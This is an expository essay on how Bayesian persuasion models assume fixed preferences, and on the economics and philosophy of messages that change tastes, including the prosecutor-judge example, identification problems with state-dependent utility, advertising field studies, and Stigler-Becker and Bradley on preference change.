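# Messages that change preferences: a limit of Bayesian persuasion models

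## What does Bayesian persuasion assume about the person being persuaded?

Bayesian persuasion is an economic model of how one person can influence another by controlling what the other learns. A sender decides what evidence a receiver will see, and the receiver draws the correct conclusion from it and then acts. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, gave the model its standard form and applied it to prosecutors, lobbyists and sellers. Economists have since applied it to bank stress tests, quality certificates and clinical trials, and it is now central to information design, the wider study of choosing what others learn to influence what they do.

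In this model, a message can change the receiver's beliefs but not her preferences. Ordinary persuasion does not obviously work this way. An advertisement, a sermon or a long conversation may leave people wanting something they did not want before, or caring more about one side of a choice whose facts they already knew. How much of the theory still holds in such cases depends on which parts of it assume fixed preferences.

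### The model

The receiver has to choose an action without knowing some fact that matters to her, called the state. In a criminal trial, the state is whether the defendant is guilty. Her prior belief is the probability she assigns to each state before she hears anything, and the sender starts with the same prior. Her utility function assigns a number to each combination of action and state according to how good it is for her, and she chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The sender has his own utility function, which depends on her action.

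A signal is a message whose probability depends on the state, so it is evidence about the state. For example, a forensic test is a signal if it comes back positive more often for the guilty than for the innocent. The sender decides only which signal to use, meaning how likely each message is in each state. When the message arrives, the receiver uses Bayes' rule to update her prior belief to a posterior belief.

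The model also assumes that the sender commits to a test before anyone knows the result, that the receiver knows which test he picked, and that the sender cannot hide or alter the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that this is a strong assumption, but they list settings where it is roughly true: American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and the major medical journals accept only those randomised trials that researchers registered before enrolling patients. They also prove that a sender who cannot commit never gains more than one who can. The model therefore gives an upper bound on what communication can achieve, at least when it works through beliefs.

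### The prosecutor and the judge

Their main example has two states, guilty and innocent, and two actions, convict and acquit. The judge gets utility 1 for the just action and 0 for the unjust one, so she convicts whenever she believes guilt is at least as likely as innocence (the model breaks ties in the sender's favour). The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both initially believe the probability of guilt is 0.3.

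If the prosecutor presents nothing, the judge's probability of guilt stays at 0.3 and she always acquits. If he runs an investigation that always reveals the truth, she convicts the guilty 30% and nobody else. He can do better with a deliberately imperfect test that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 innocent, so the test reports "guilty" for 30 + (3/7 × 70) = 60 people. Half of those 60 are guilty, so a judge who sees that report has a posterior of exactly 0.5 and convicts. The test reports "innocent" for the other 40, and she can be certain that those reports are true.

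| Investigation | Judge convicts | Judge decides justly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70% |
| Fully revealing | 30% | 100% |
| Best for the prosecutor | 60% | 70% |

The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions. She makes no mistake in reasoning, and still convicts 60% of all defendants. The prosecutor cannot raise this share, because if one more innocent defendant received a "guilty" result, the judge's posterior probability of guilt given that result would fall below 0.5 and she would stop convicting.

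The sender is limited by Bayes plausibility, which requires the receiver's possible posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, to average to her prior. Here 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is the only restriction, since for any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, some signal produces it. The sender can therefore choose among these distributions directly, without considering particular tests or witnesses.

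That gives a simple way to find his best result. Write μ for the receiver's belief, μ₀ for her prior, v̂(μ) for the sender's expected payoff when she holds belief μ and acts on it, and τ(μ) for the probability that the signal brings her to μ. Then the best he can do is

V(μ₀) = max over τ of Σ τ(μ) v̂(μ), subject to Σ τ(μ) μ = μ₀.

On a graph of v̂ against beliefs, a signal that splits the prior into two posteriors corresponds to a straight line joining the points at those posteriors. The sender's expected value is the height of that line at the prior. V is the highest such value at each prior. It is the concave closure of v̂, meaning the lowest concave curve that never falls below v̂. For the prosecutor, v̂ is 0 for beliefs under 0.5 and 1 from there on, so V equals 2μ up to a belief of 0.5 and stays at 1 after that. At a prior of 0.3, V is 0.6, which is the 60% conviction rate. The sender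 gains from persuasion exactly when V is above v̂ at the prior.

### Why the signal does not hurt her

With the investigation that is best for the prosecutor, the judge decides correctly 70% of the time, exactly as often as she would without an investigation. Out of every 100 defendants, she now convicts 30 who are innocent, but she no longer acquits 30 who are guilty. So the prosecutor gets all the benefit of the information, while the judge is no worse off.

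This holds in general. The statistician I. J. Good published the theorem behind it in 1967, and both Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, and Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, set out the proof. Let a₀ be the action the receiver would take with no signal. After any message she can still take a₀, and she gives it up only for something that now scores at least as high. So at every posterior, the action she picks does at least as well as a₀. Now average over the messages. Since the posteriors average back to the prior, the average score of a₀ is just the score it had at the start:

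Σ τ(μ) max over a of E_μ[u(a, ω)] ≥ Σ τ(μ) E_μ[u(a₀, ω)] = E_μ₀[u(a₀, ω)].

Here u is her utility function, ω is the state and E_μ is the expectation under belief μ. The left end is the utility she can expect with the signal, and the right end is the utility she can expect without it. This guarantee does not depend on the sender's motives, but it holds only on average. A particular message can still mislead her, as the "guilty" report does half the time.

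The whole line uses the same utility function u. Neth explicitly assumes that utility stays fixed through learning and sets aside the cases in which it does not. Both the inequality and the equality depend on this assumption. If a message changes the receiver's utility function, she will then choose whatever is best by the new function, and that choice may be worse than a₀ by the old one, so the inequality can fail. Scoring each outcome by the tastes she has when she acts restores the inequality but breaks the equality, because if different messages leave her with different tastes, the scores of a₀ no longer average to what she could have expected without the signal.

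Suppose the prosecutor in the trial example offers no evidence, only a speech that makes the judge care more about catching the guilty. A just conviction is now worth 2.5 to her, while a just acquittal is still worth 1. At her prior of 0.3, convicting has an expected value of 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 and acquitting has 0.7. She therefore convicts every defendant, whereas evidence alone could have secured convictions in at most 60% of cases. Her belief about guilt stays at 0.3. By her old utility function, her expected utility falls from 0.7 to 0.3, but by her new one, convicting is the better choice, at 0.75 against 0.7. The standard model has no rule for choosing which function to use when evaluating the outcome for her, because it needs only one.

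The guarantee depends on more than fixed utility. Skyrms points out that getting the information must not itself alter the situation, as it does when a man who has to keep a match dry lights it to make sure. The receiver must also be certain that she will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. Neth shows that someone who gives even a modest probability to updating badly can rationally refuse free information. A change in u can undo the guarantee even for a receiver who handles evidence perfectly and knows it.

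Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest in closing that if persuasion systematically harms receivers, limited rationality may be involved. That is a fair inference within their model, which holds preferences fixed. In real cases of harm, though, the receivers may have reasoned well enough and come away with different preferences.

### Where the boundary of the model runs

Kamenica and Gentzkow divide the ways of getting someone to do something into incentives and persuasion. They define incentives as anything that changes marginal utility, including payment, coercion and the supply of complementary goods, and persuasion as anything that changes beliefs. They assume throughout that the sender cannot affect the receiver's payoffs, and in the working-paper version (Kamenica and Gentzkow 2009) they say they take preferences and initial beliefs as given.

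In *Paying and Persuading* (Luo, 2025), the sender can use both information and payments. In the paper's example, a manager wants an employee to take on a project that probably suits the employee badly. Well-chosen information alone gives the manager an expected payoff of 5/8, and adding a bonus raises it to 3/4. The bonus adds money to one option, but the employee weighs that money against the same likes and dislikes as before.

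The prosecutor's speech is harder to classify. Strictly by the definition, it is an incentive because it changes marginal utility, but nobody has paid or threatened the judge. Gentzkow himself has drawn the line differently. In *Persuasion*, a survey of field evidence, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009) count as persuasive any message from a sender with at least a potential interest in changing the receiver's behaviour, and they divide models of its effect into belief-based and preference-based ones. The survey thus defines persuasion by the means used rather than, as the theory does, by the effect. They accept the guarantee for rational receivers in simple belief-based models, but say that welfare is harder to judge when persuasion works through emotion or a change of preference.

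The model allows for a sender who is unsure what the receiver wants. In an extension by Kamenica and Gentzkow, her preferences depend on something the sender cannot see, so he averages over the possibilities and the same method still works. *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (2026) studies changes in the receiver's utilities, but it too takes her utility function as given, along with the states and the prior. Uncertainty about fixed preferences is a much milder problem than a message that changes them.

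Research on Bayesian persuasion has mostly not focused on messages that change the receiver's preferences. In *Bayesian persuasion and information design*, Kamenica, Kim and Zapechelnyuk (2021) named the fully rational Bayesian receiver and the sender's free choice of signal as the assumptions that most needed relaxing. The alternatives they listed for the receiver mainly concern how she forms beliefs or copes with ambiguity. A recent exception is *Bayesian Risk Preference Persuasion* (2026), in which the sender tries to shift the receiver's attitude to risk. Even there, her new attitude follows from her posterior belief, so the sender still works by choosing a distribution of posterior beliefs.

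### Three things a message might change

A driver prefers to take the motorway home because it is faster. When the radio reports a crash, she takes the back road. Her preference has reversed only because she now believes the back road is faster, and she still wants to get home early. Her preference for the motorway was a derived preference, which is one held because of what the person believes an option will lead to. New information can reverse a derived preference, and Bayesian persuasion handles this well. The judge's preference for acquittal is also derived. She wants justice, and which verdict she prefers depends on what she thinks the defendant did.

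Suppose a man is choosing between two flats, one cheaper and one closer to work, and already knows the rents and travel times. The letting agent talks for ten minutes about mornings on a crowded train, and he takes the closer flat. He has made that journey for years, so he may have learned nothing, but the journey now counts for more in his choice. If a flat's appeal is the sum of its features, each multiplied by a weight, then his beliefs are about how much of each feature the flat has, and the agent has changed a weight. *Toward a Psychology of Framing Effects* (Nelson, Oxley and Clawson, 1997) makes a similar distinction in politics, between framing and theories of persuasion that focus on belief change. A sender who can choose the frame as well as the evidence has more ways to influence a decision than the prosecutor had.

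A fundamental preference is one that does not depend on the holder's beliefs about what an option will lead to. For example, a girl with no interest in birds might hear her aunt talk about them all summer and by autumn want to see a kingfisher for its own sake. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), hold that fundamental preferences do sometimes change, without people having learned anything about something they already wanted. They also describe the traditional doubt that only our information ever changes, even when our preferences seem to. On that view, the girl has only discovered something she was always going to enjoy.

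There is no sharp boundary between these cases. After the speech, the judge might have a new fundamental preference, or she might have temporarily changed the weight she gives an old one and return to normal by the next morning. Her verdict looks the same either way. DellaVigna and Gentzkow note that framing and salience can also affect how people form beliefs, so it is difficult to tell from behaviour alone whether a message worked through beliefs or preferences.

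## Can we tell a changed preference from a changed belief?

Suppose the prosecutor gives a milder speech than the one described earlier, and the judge afterwards convicts on weaker evidence than she used to need. She may now care more about catching the guilty, or she may have come to think this defendant probably did it. Both explanations fit her verdicts equally well, so an observer who sees only the evidence and the verdicts cannot tell which is right by collecting more cases.

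### The same verdicts from two different changes

This is easiest to see in odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.3 means odds of 3/7. The likelihood ratio of a message is how many times more likely the message is when the defendant is guilty than when he is innocent. By Bayes' rule, the judge's odds after the message are her prior odds multiplied by this ratio. If she convicts whenever her probability of guilt reaches a threshold t, she convicts when

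likelihood ratio × μ₀/(1 − μ₀) ≥ t/(1 − t).

In the original example, the judge's prior odds of guilt are 3/7 and her threshold odds for convicting are 1, so she needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 7/3 to convict. The prosecutor's best test produces a ratio of exactly 7/3.

The threshold comes from her utility function. If a just conviction is worth a to her and a just acquittal is worth b, convicting is better when μa ≥ (1 − μ)b, so t = b/(a + b). With b = 1, a speech that raises a from 1 to 1.5 lowers her threshold from 0.5 to 0.4. Her threshold odds fall to 2/3, and the evidence she needs falls to (2/3) ÷ (3/7) = 14/9.

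The speech could instead leave her utilities unchanged and raise her prior to 9/23, or about 0.39. Her prior odds would then be 9/14, and the likelihood ratio she needs to convict would again be 14/9. In either case, the prosecutor can switch to a looser test that returns "guilty" for all the guilty defendants and 9 in 14 of the innocent ones. Out of every 100 defendants, she then convicts all 30 who are guilty and 45 of the 70 who are innocent, or 75%.

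| | Lower threshold | Higher prior |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of guilt before the test | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Probability she needs to convict | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Likelihood ratio she needs | 14/9 | 14/9 |
| Defendants she convicts | 75% | 75% |
| Probability of guilt after a "guilty" report | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| "Guilty" reports she expects | 75% | 78% |
| Verdict if she accepts that the chance of guilt is exactly 45% | Convict | Acquit |

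The 75% in both columns holds if 30% of defendants really are guilty, whatever she believes. Her verdicts depend only on the ratio of μ₀a to (1 − μ₀)b, so they reveal probability multiplied by utility, but neither one separately.

The difference between the columns matters for the judge but not for the prosecutor. In both, she decides 55 cases in 100 correctly, while acquitting everyone would have got 70 right. If her preferences changed, she has lost nothing by her new standard, which counts a correct conviction as 1.5 correct acquittals, so her score is 30 × 1.5 + 25 = 70, the same as for acquitting everyone. If her prior rose for no good reason, her standard hasn't changed, and by it she makes 15 more mistakes per 100 cases than she would by acquitting everyone.

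### State-dependent utility

Economists know this as the identification problem. It arises whenever utility is state-dependent, meaning that the value of an outcome to someone depends on which state of the world is the true one. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, sets it out in general form. Take a person with belief μ and a utility function u_s for each state s. Pick any other belief μ̃ that rules out no state, and multiply each u_s by μ(s)/μ̃(s). For every option f,

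Σ μ̃(s) × [μ(s)/μ̃(s)] × u_s(f) = Σ μ(s) × u_s(f),

so the two descriptions rank all options identically. Even a complete record of what the person would choose from every possible menu could not show which is right.

His example is a woman whose paralysed husband may recover, in which case money would be worth more to her. Suppose she gives him an even chance of recovery, and a euro would be worth twice as much to her if he recovered. She will then bet as though his chance were two in three. The usual response is to assume that utility does not depend on the state. Leonard Savage, whose theory rests on that assumption, admitted in a letter to Robert Aumann that the problem was serious, but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

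Some kinds of state-dependence can be detected from behaviour. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines a husband who would become more cautious about money if his wife died in an operation, which he thinks has an even chance of failing. With a prize of 100, he would rather bet on an event of probability 0.1 that can happen only if she survives than on the operation failing. With a prize of 9, he would rather bet on failure. No fixed set of beliefs and single utility function for money could produce both choices, so an observer can at least rule out that combination. Simply rescaling utilities, as in the judge's case, produces no such inconsistency.

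Edi Karni and his co-authors have tried to solve the problem by adding a different kind of data. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, consider what the person would prefer if the states had some hypothetical probabilities, and require her actual preferences to be consistent with these hypothetical ones. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out that this system does not guarantee a unique belief, because it relies on an arbitrarily chosen auxiliary probability, but that a separate system first designed by Karni and Schmeidler does guarantee one. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalises Karni and Schmeidler's main result, using a second set of preferences over lotteries in which both the state and the prize are uncertain.

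The last row of the table applies the same idea to the judge. If she would convict someone who had exactly a 45% chance of being guilty, her threshold has dropped. But we would have to ask her, and her answer is only as reliable as her ability to predict what she would do. Baccelli argues that every complete solution has this limitation and must use preferences that choices alone don't reveal.

An observer usually has not seen all the evidence the receiver has. Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, show that if nothing restricts what subjects may conjecture about the experiment, any behaviour is consistent with standard updating, including patterns that look like overconfidence or stubbornness. The theory becomes testable when the design limits those conjectures, for instance by generating the information during the session. Lipnowski and Ravid (2022),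 in *Predicting Choice from Information Costs*, find similarly that when people choose what to learn, even an analyst who knows their exact learning costs cannot rule out any pattern of choice without some restriction on their utilities.

### Whether beliefs average back to the prior

Bayes plausibility looks like a natural test. If the speech moves every judge who hears it from 0.3 to 9/23, their average belief no longer equals the prior, so the speech is not working as a signal does in the standard model.

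The test needs measured beliefs, though. If an observer infers beliefs from verdicts and assumes the threshold is still 0.5, they will record the same rise in belief even if only the threshold fell. With measured beliefs, a change in preferences alone passes the test, because the judge's probability of guilt stays at 0.3. Failing the test therefore suggests bad updating more than new preferences.

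The judge may even be applying Bayes' rule correctly. Suppose she thinks, before the trial, that this prosecutor drops 7 cases in 30, all of them against innocent people, and gives his speech in the rest. When she hears the speech, Bayes' rule raises her probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.3 ÷ (23/30) = 9/23. If he in fact never drops a case, her probability rises every time, and her only error is about how often he drops cases.

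Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, proves that an explanation of this sort is nearly always available. With finitely many states and a prior that excludes none of them, any distribution of posteriors is consistent with Bayes' rule under some belief about the messages. Posteriors must average to the prior only if receivers are right about how often each message occurs. Shmaya and Yariv give a weaker condition. With two states, it requires that if any beliefs move, some go up and others go down. Molavi shows that this condition depends on receivers being right about which messages can occur, though not about how often. Judges who all become more suspicious violate it too, but it doesn't apply to the judge who wrongly thinks the prosecutor drops cases, because he is wrong about which messages can occur.

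### Measuring beliefs alongside choices

A more direct approach is to ask the judge for her probability of guilt before and after the speech. If it stays at 0.3 while she starts to convict on weaker evidence, her preferences have probably changed. This assumes that she reports the belief she acts on. Economists often encourage this by paying people for accurate reports, but a payment that depends on the state is a bet, so the identification problem returns. Baccelli describes an election expert who so dreads one candidate's victory that no payoff would matter to her if he won, which would make her bets useless as a forecast.

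Tsakas proposes eliciting beliefs about a proxy instead. The proxy must be related to the state, and the person must not care about it separately once the state is settled. In his example, the paralysed man enters a trial in which he has a 50% chance of getting a new drug and otherwise gets a placebo. Once it is settled whether he recovers, his wife does not care which he took. So bets on "drug" or "placebo" that pay only if he recovers show how likely she thinks it is that he got the drug in that case, and bets that pay only if he stays paralysed show how likely she thinks it is if he does not recover.

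Suppose these bets show that she would put the chance that he had the drug at 3/4 if he recovered and at 1/3 if he did not. Her overall probability of recovery, x, must then satisfy (3/4)x + (1/3)(1 − x) = 1/2, which gives x = 0.4. By Bayes' rule, her probability of recovery on the placebo is (1/4 × 0.4) ÷ 1/2 = 0.2. The calculation does not use the value of money to her in either state. Tsakas compares the method to instrumental variables in statistics because it replaces an implausible assumption with one that is easier to defend. A researcher studying persuasion could run the procedure on two random groups, only one of which had heard the message.

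An analyst can also learn from how often people choose each option. *Bayesian Identification* (Lu 2019) shows that these frequencies reveal both beliefs and state-dependent utilities if the analyst can compare two treatments, one strictly more informative than the other. One treatment is enough if the analyst knows the signal exactly. Lu suggests using the method to identify biases in hiring, lending and medical advice. The courtroom example illustrates how frequencies add information. If the judge's prior of 9/23 were also the true rate of guilt, the looser test would lead to convictions in 78% of cases, not 75%. But if her prior is wrong, the analyst can't infer it from the conviction rate, which then reflects the true rate of guilt, not her belief. Tsakas also objects that the method needs many independent observations, which nobody can collect for a one-off event.

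People may also care about what they believe, for instance because they enjoy thinking well of their own abilities. *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences* (Salonia, 2025) shows how to recover such people's prior beliefs, tastes and updating rules together. Choices between sources of information are not enough if the person is Bayesian, because the posteriors from every source average to the same prior and the differences in taste cancel out. Salonia therefore looks at choices that also determine which options will be open later. For example, a donor may be able to learn how much of her gift will reach the recipient. If she wants the information but also wants to fix in advance how much she will give after each possible answer, she seems to expect that she would otherwise distort what she learns. The method depends on people foreseeing their own distortions, so it would be less useful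 for someone who doesn't foresee how a speech will affect them.

A message can also change both a person's beliefs and her preferences. *Information-dependent Utilities and Beliefs* (Dillenberger, Krishna and Sadowski, 2020) models a person whose choice of what to learn changes both what she believes and how much she values outcomes, perhaps because success is more satisfying after a well-informed decision than after a lucky one.

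### Evidence from advertising and other field studies

Studies of persuasion outside the laboratory rarely measure beliefs this carefully, so researchers have looked for cases where the two explanations predict different behaviour. DellaVigna and Gentzkow call a model belief-based if the message works by changing what receivers believe, whether or not the receivers reason well. This category includes Bayesian persuasion and models in which people forget, count the same news twice or ignore the sender's motives. Their preference-based category includes any model in which the message affects behaviour independently of beliefs, such as one in which an advertisement itself makes a product more enjoyable. They admit that this stretches the word "preference".

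If a message works through beliefs, it should usually have less effect on people who already know a lot. Ackerberg (2001), in *Empirically Distinguishing Informative and Prestige Effects of Advertising*, applied this to a newly launched yogurt, Yoplait 150. He argued that an advertisement that informs should mainly affect people who have never tried the brand, while one that gives it prestige should also affect experienced buyers. He matched households' supermarket purchases with the television commercials they had been exposed to. One extra commercial a week had the same effect as a 10-cent price cut on households that had never bought the yogurt. The effect on households that had bought it was about a fifth as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In *Advertising, learning, and consumer choice in experience good markets* (2003), he fitted a model that allowed for both learning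 and prestige, and again found that the advertising mainly informed.

Because the study was not an experiment, it has to assume that exposure to the commercials was unrelated to households' existing taste for yogurt. That would be false if the company bought slots in programmes that likely buyers watched. The estimate for experienced buyers is also imprecise. Adamopoulos, in slides with the same title, reproduces a version with coefficients of 2.31 for inexperienced households and 0.43 (standard error 1.21) for experienced ones. The data therefore cannot rule out a prestige effect on experienced buyers as big as the whole effect on newcomers. The argument also assumes that prestige affects both groups equally, but people who have never tasted a yogurt may have a less settled attitude to it and so be easier to influence by image alone.

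Bayesian receivers should also discount a sender who has a motive to mislead. If the judge learns that the prosecutor gives the same speech in every case, the speech is no evidence of guilt, and her probability of guilt should return to 0.3. If she still convicts on weaker evidence, that doesn't show that her preferences changed, because people often fail to discount even when only beliefs are involved. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore in which people guessed the number of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had a closer view. The experimenters always paid the guessers for accuracy, so the guessers had no reason to prefer high numbers. Yet when the advisers were paid for high guesses instead of accurate ones, and everyone knew it, the guesses were 28% higher. The same survey reports that small investors tend to follow "buy" recommendations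 from analysts whose firms have banking business with the company, while large investors ignore them. A receiver's failure to respond to credibility is therefore poor evidence that her preferences changed, though responding to it is decent evidence that her beliefs did.

Preference-based models predict that content may matter even when it conveys no information. Bertrand, Karlan and colleagues, in *What's Advertising Content Worth?*, tested this with a South African consumer lender that mailed loan offers to 53,194 previous clients. They randomised the monthly interest rate (from 3.25% to 11.75%), the deadline and the content of the letter, including the photograph, the number of example loans and whether the letter suggested a use for the money. Demand rose most when the letter showed one example loan instead of several, suggested no use for the loan, or included a photograph of an attractive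 woman. Each of these raised demand about as much as cutting the monthly rate by two percentage points. Comparisons with competitors' prices made no clear difference.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow report that 9.1% of clients whose letter had the woman's photograph applied for a loan, against 8.5% of those whose letter had no photograph. Cutting the monthly interest rate from 6.5% to 4.5% raised applications by the same amount. A two-point cut in a monthly rate is a lot of money, so the finding is as much about how little clients responded to price as about how strongly they responded to a picture. Together, the content features were only marginally significant, and Bertrand and colleagues say it was hard to predict which would matter.

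Still, the photograph is hard to explain as information about the loan, particularly for people who had borrowed from this lender before, though such an explanation is not impossible. A costly or polished letter might suggest a sound firm, and a page with four example loans might make borrowing look complicated. DellaVigna and Gentzkow point out that, in general, apparently empty content can still be a signal, and they see no single theory that explains the pattern of results. Randomising the letters shows that the photograph caused the extra applications, but not how it did so.

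Their survey also treats going out of one's way to avoid a message as a sign of preference-based persuasion, since free information should not make a rational person worse off. When fundraisers left a notice on people's doors the day before visiting, 10% to 25% fewer households were at home, and giving fell by 30% if the notice had a "Do Not Disturb" box to tick. The householders were probably avoiding the discomfort of refusing in person, which they could feel even if the visit would not have changed their preferences. The person in Neth's example, who refuses free evidence because she expects to handle it badly, would also avoid a message without any change of preference.

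### Making the facts known

One simple test is to tell people all the facts and see whether the message still has an effect. This works quite well for the man choosing between two flats. If he knows the rents and travel times and the agent's talk still changes his choice, a mistake about those facts cannot explain the change.

This test does not work for the judge, at least in its obvious form. Once she knows whether the defendant did it, she convicts the guilty and acquits the innocent, whichever column of the table she is in. The lower threshold affects her verdict only while she is uncertain. A better experiment would fix the probability and leave the state unknown, for example by drawing defendants at random from a group in which everyone agrees that 45 in 100 are guilty. A judge who still had a threshold of 0.5 would acquit, and one whose threshold had dropped to 0.4 would convict. For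 this to work, she would have to accept the 45% as her own probability, without adjusting it for what the speech had led her to suspect.

The researcher must also have listed every fact that matters to the choice. The man may know the exact rent and travel time and still be unsure how tired the journey will make him after another five years. If the agent changed his estimate of how tired he will be, and the researcher didn't measure that estimate, the researcher will mistake a changed belief for a changed preference.

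## Is every apparent change of taste really a change of belief?

Perhaps every reported change of taste rests on a belief that nobody measured, like the man's estimate of how tired his journey will make him. Two Chicago economists, Stigler and Becker (1977), make the classic case for this view in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They take the Latin maxim, that there is no disputing about tastes, to mean that nobody argues about tastes because, like the Rocky Mountains, they will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. The more usual reading is that an argument has to stop when it reaches tastes. On Stigler and Becker's reading, an economist who sees behaviour change should keep looking for a change in prices or incomes.

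### Fixed tastes for things that no shop sells

In the usual theory of consumer choice, people get utility from the goods they buy. In Stigler and Becker's version, they get it from what they produce at home with those goods, using their own time and skill. These products, which Stigler and Becker call commodities, include music appreciation and social prestige. A commodity has no market price, but it has a shadow price, which is what it costs the household to produce one more unit. The household's tastes for commodities never change, but its shadow prices change whenever its wages, skills or knowledge do.

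The economist Alfred Marshall wrote that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker reply that the man has built up "music capital", or skill at listening. Suppose an hour of his time is worth £20. If an hour's listening gives him 2 units of appreciation, each unit costs him £10. If practice raises that to 5 units, each costs £4, so he consumes more of them. He may not listen for longer, however. Going from 10 units a week to 20 would cut his listening from 5 hours to 4, while going to 30 would raise it to 6. Their full model adds that listening now makes later listening more productive, which gives young people an extra reason to start.

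Heroin has the opposite effect. Each dose produces euphoria but reduces the user's capacity for it later, so the shadow price of euphoria rises. If his demand for euphoria is inelastic, meaning that it falls only a little when the price rises, he takes more and more heroin while getting less and less euphoria.

The listener has gained a skill and the addict has lost a capacity, but neither change requires learning a new fact. Stigler and Becker explain every apparent change of taste as a change in prices or incomes, which a change of belief may or may not have caused. So even they do not claim that every apparent change of taste is a change of belief.

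### Advertising as a price cut

Beliefs matter most in their account of advertising. John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that the central function of advertising is to create desires. Stigler and Becker consider it neither necessary nor useful to think so. In their simplest version,

Z = g(A)x,

where x is the amount of the product a household uses, A is the advertising that reaches it and Z is the amount of the commodity it gets. More advertising raises g, and the shadow price of Z is the product's price divided by g.

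Suppose scent costs £20 a bottle, and a woman believes that each bottle gives her one unit of elegance. Elegance then costs her £20 a unit, and at that price she wants 2 units a year, so she buys 2 bottles. A campaign convinces her that a bottle gives 2 units. Elegance now costs her £10 a unit, and if she wants 8 units at that price, she buys 4 bottles. Her demand for elegance at each price has not changed, but an observer who sees her buy twice as much scent at the same price concludes that she likes it more.

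The difference is substantive because the campaign can also fail in a predictable way. If she wanted only 3 units of elegance at £10, she would buy one and a half bottles, fewer than before. Stigler and Becker conclude that, other things being equal, advertising is most profitable when demand for the commodity is elastic, as it is when there are many other ways to get it. A jeweller with unique designs may still compete with furs, large cars and elaborate parties as a source of prestige, and so has a strong reason to advertise. On the conventional view, firms in perfectly competitive markets have no reason to advertise.

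Their account differs from Bayesian persuasion because they allow the knowledge that advertising produces to be "real or fancied". Suppose that before the campaign the woman thought a bottle would yield 2 units with probability 1/3 and half a unit with probability 2/3, for an average of 1. A Bayesian sender could bring her to expect 2 units at most a third of the time, because her expectations must average 1 and can never fall below a half. A campaign that brings every customer like her to expect 2 units does something a Bayesian sender could not, unless the customers are all mistaken about when firms run such campaigns. If a bottle really yields half a unit, she spends £80 expecting 8 units and gets 2. Her tastes have not changed, but the guarantee that a signal cannot hurt the receiver on average does not apply to her.

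### The advertisement as a product

Becker later proposed an account of advertising that does not need knowledge of either kind. Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, treat an advertisement as something people consume and as a complement to the product, meaning that having more of one makes the other more valuable. In Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*, an article on their theory, Murphy compares the pair to films and popcorn. The argument is that nobody says a horror film changes people's tastes, since some people simply like being frightened, and so we should not say that an advertisement changes people's tastes when it makes them want a product.

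An advertisement can lead someone to buy a product even if it lowers her utility. Suppose a face cream costs £5. Measured in pounds, a woman's utility is 0 without the cream and 4 with it, before paying, so she does not buy it. An advertisement that makes her feel old lowers these figures to −6 and 0. The cream is now worth £6 to her, so she buys it. After paying, her utility is −5, but it would have been 0 if she had never seen the advertisement. Her utility function is the same in all four cases, with or without the cream and the advertisement. Becker thinks this kind of case fits consumers' behaviour better in some ways than the assumption that advertisements raise utility. He and Murphy see television programmes as compensation to viewers for the commercials.

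One study cited as evidence that advertisements complement the products they promote found that people paid more attention to advertisements for a car after they had bought it. Information about which car to choose is of little use by then, but a complement to the car is worth more once the buyer owns it. The buyers may also have been looking for reassurance that they had chosen well, so the study is only weak evidence that the advertisements were complements.

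Kamenica and Gentzkow class complementary goods as incentives, so by their definitions Becker and Murphy's advertiser is not persuading anyone. The woman with the face cream is worse off because receiving the message changed her situation, just as the man changed his by lighting his match to see whether it was dry. Keeping tastes fixed is therefore not enough to bring advertising within the Bayesian model.

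### Bradley's three models

In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009), the philosopher Richard Bradley asks how much a theory with fixed tastes can explain. He compares three models, each more general than the one before. He had worked out much of the mathematics in *The kinematics of belief and desire* (2007). In both works, he measures preferences by desirability, roughly how welcome it would be to learn that something is true.

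In the first model, classical conditioning, a person becomes certain of some fact and adopts the preferences she already had on the supposition that it was true. For example, a dinner guest prefers to bring white wine if her hosts are serving fish and red if they are serving meat. She phones to ask, and her preference follows from their answer. The driver who hears about the crash also fits this model. The model doesn't cover cases where the way someone learns a fact has effects of its own. In Bradley's example, someone finds out what too much alcohol does by drinking it, and the drinking may change her attitudes in ways that what she learned does not justify.

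Jeffrey conditioning, which takes its name from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, drops the requirement of certainty. If a person's probabilities for a set of exclusive possibilities Aᵢ shift from p(Aᵢ) to q(Aᵢ), her new probability for any other proposition B is

q(B) = Σ p(B | Aᵢ) q(Aᵢ).

This allows for half-remembered facts, things seen in bad light, and shifts in her prior beliefs that happen without her learning any definite fact. The judge whose probability of guilt rises to 9/23 after a speech that established nothing fits this model but not the first. Her fundamental desires are still fixed.

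In the third model, generalised conditioning, they can change as well. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, gives the formula for the case where beliefs stay the same and only tastes move. With v for the old desirability and w for the new,

w(X) = v(X) + Σ [w(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] p(Aᵢ | X).

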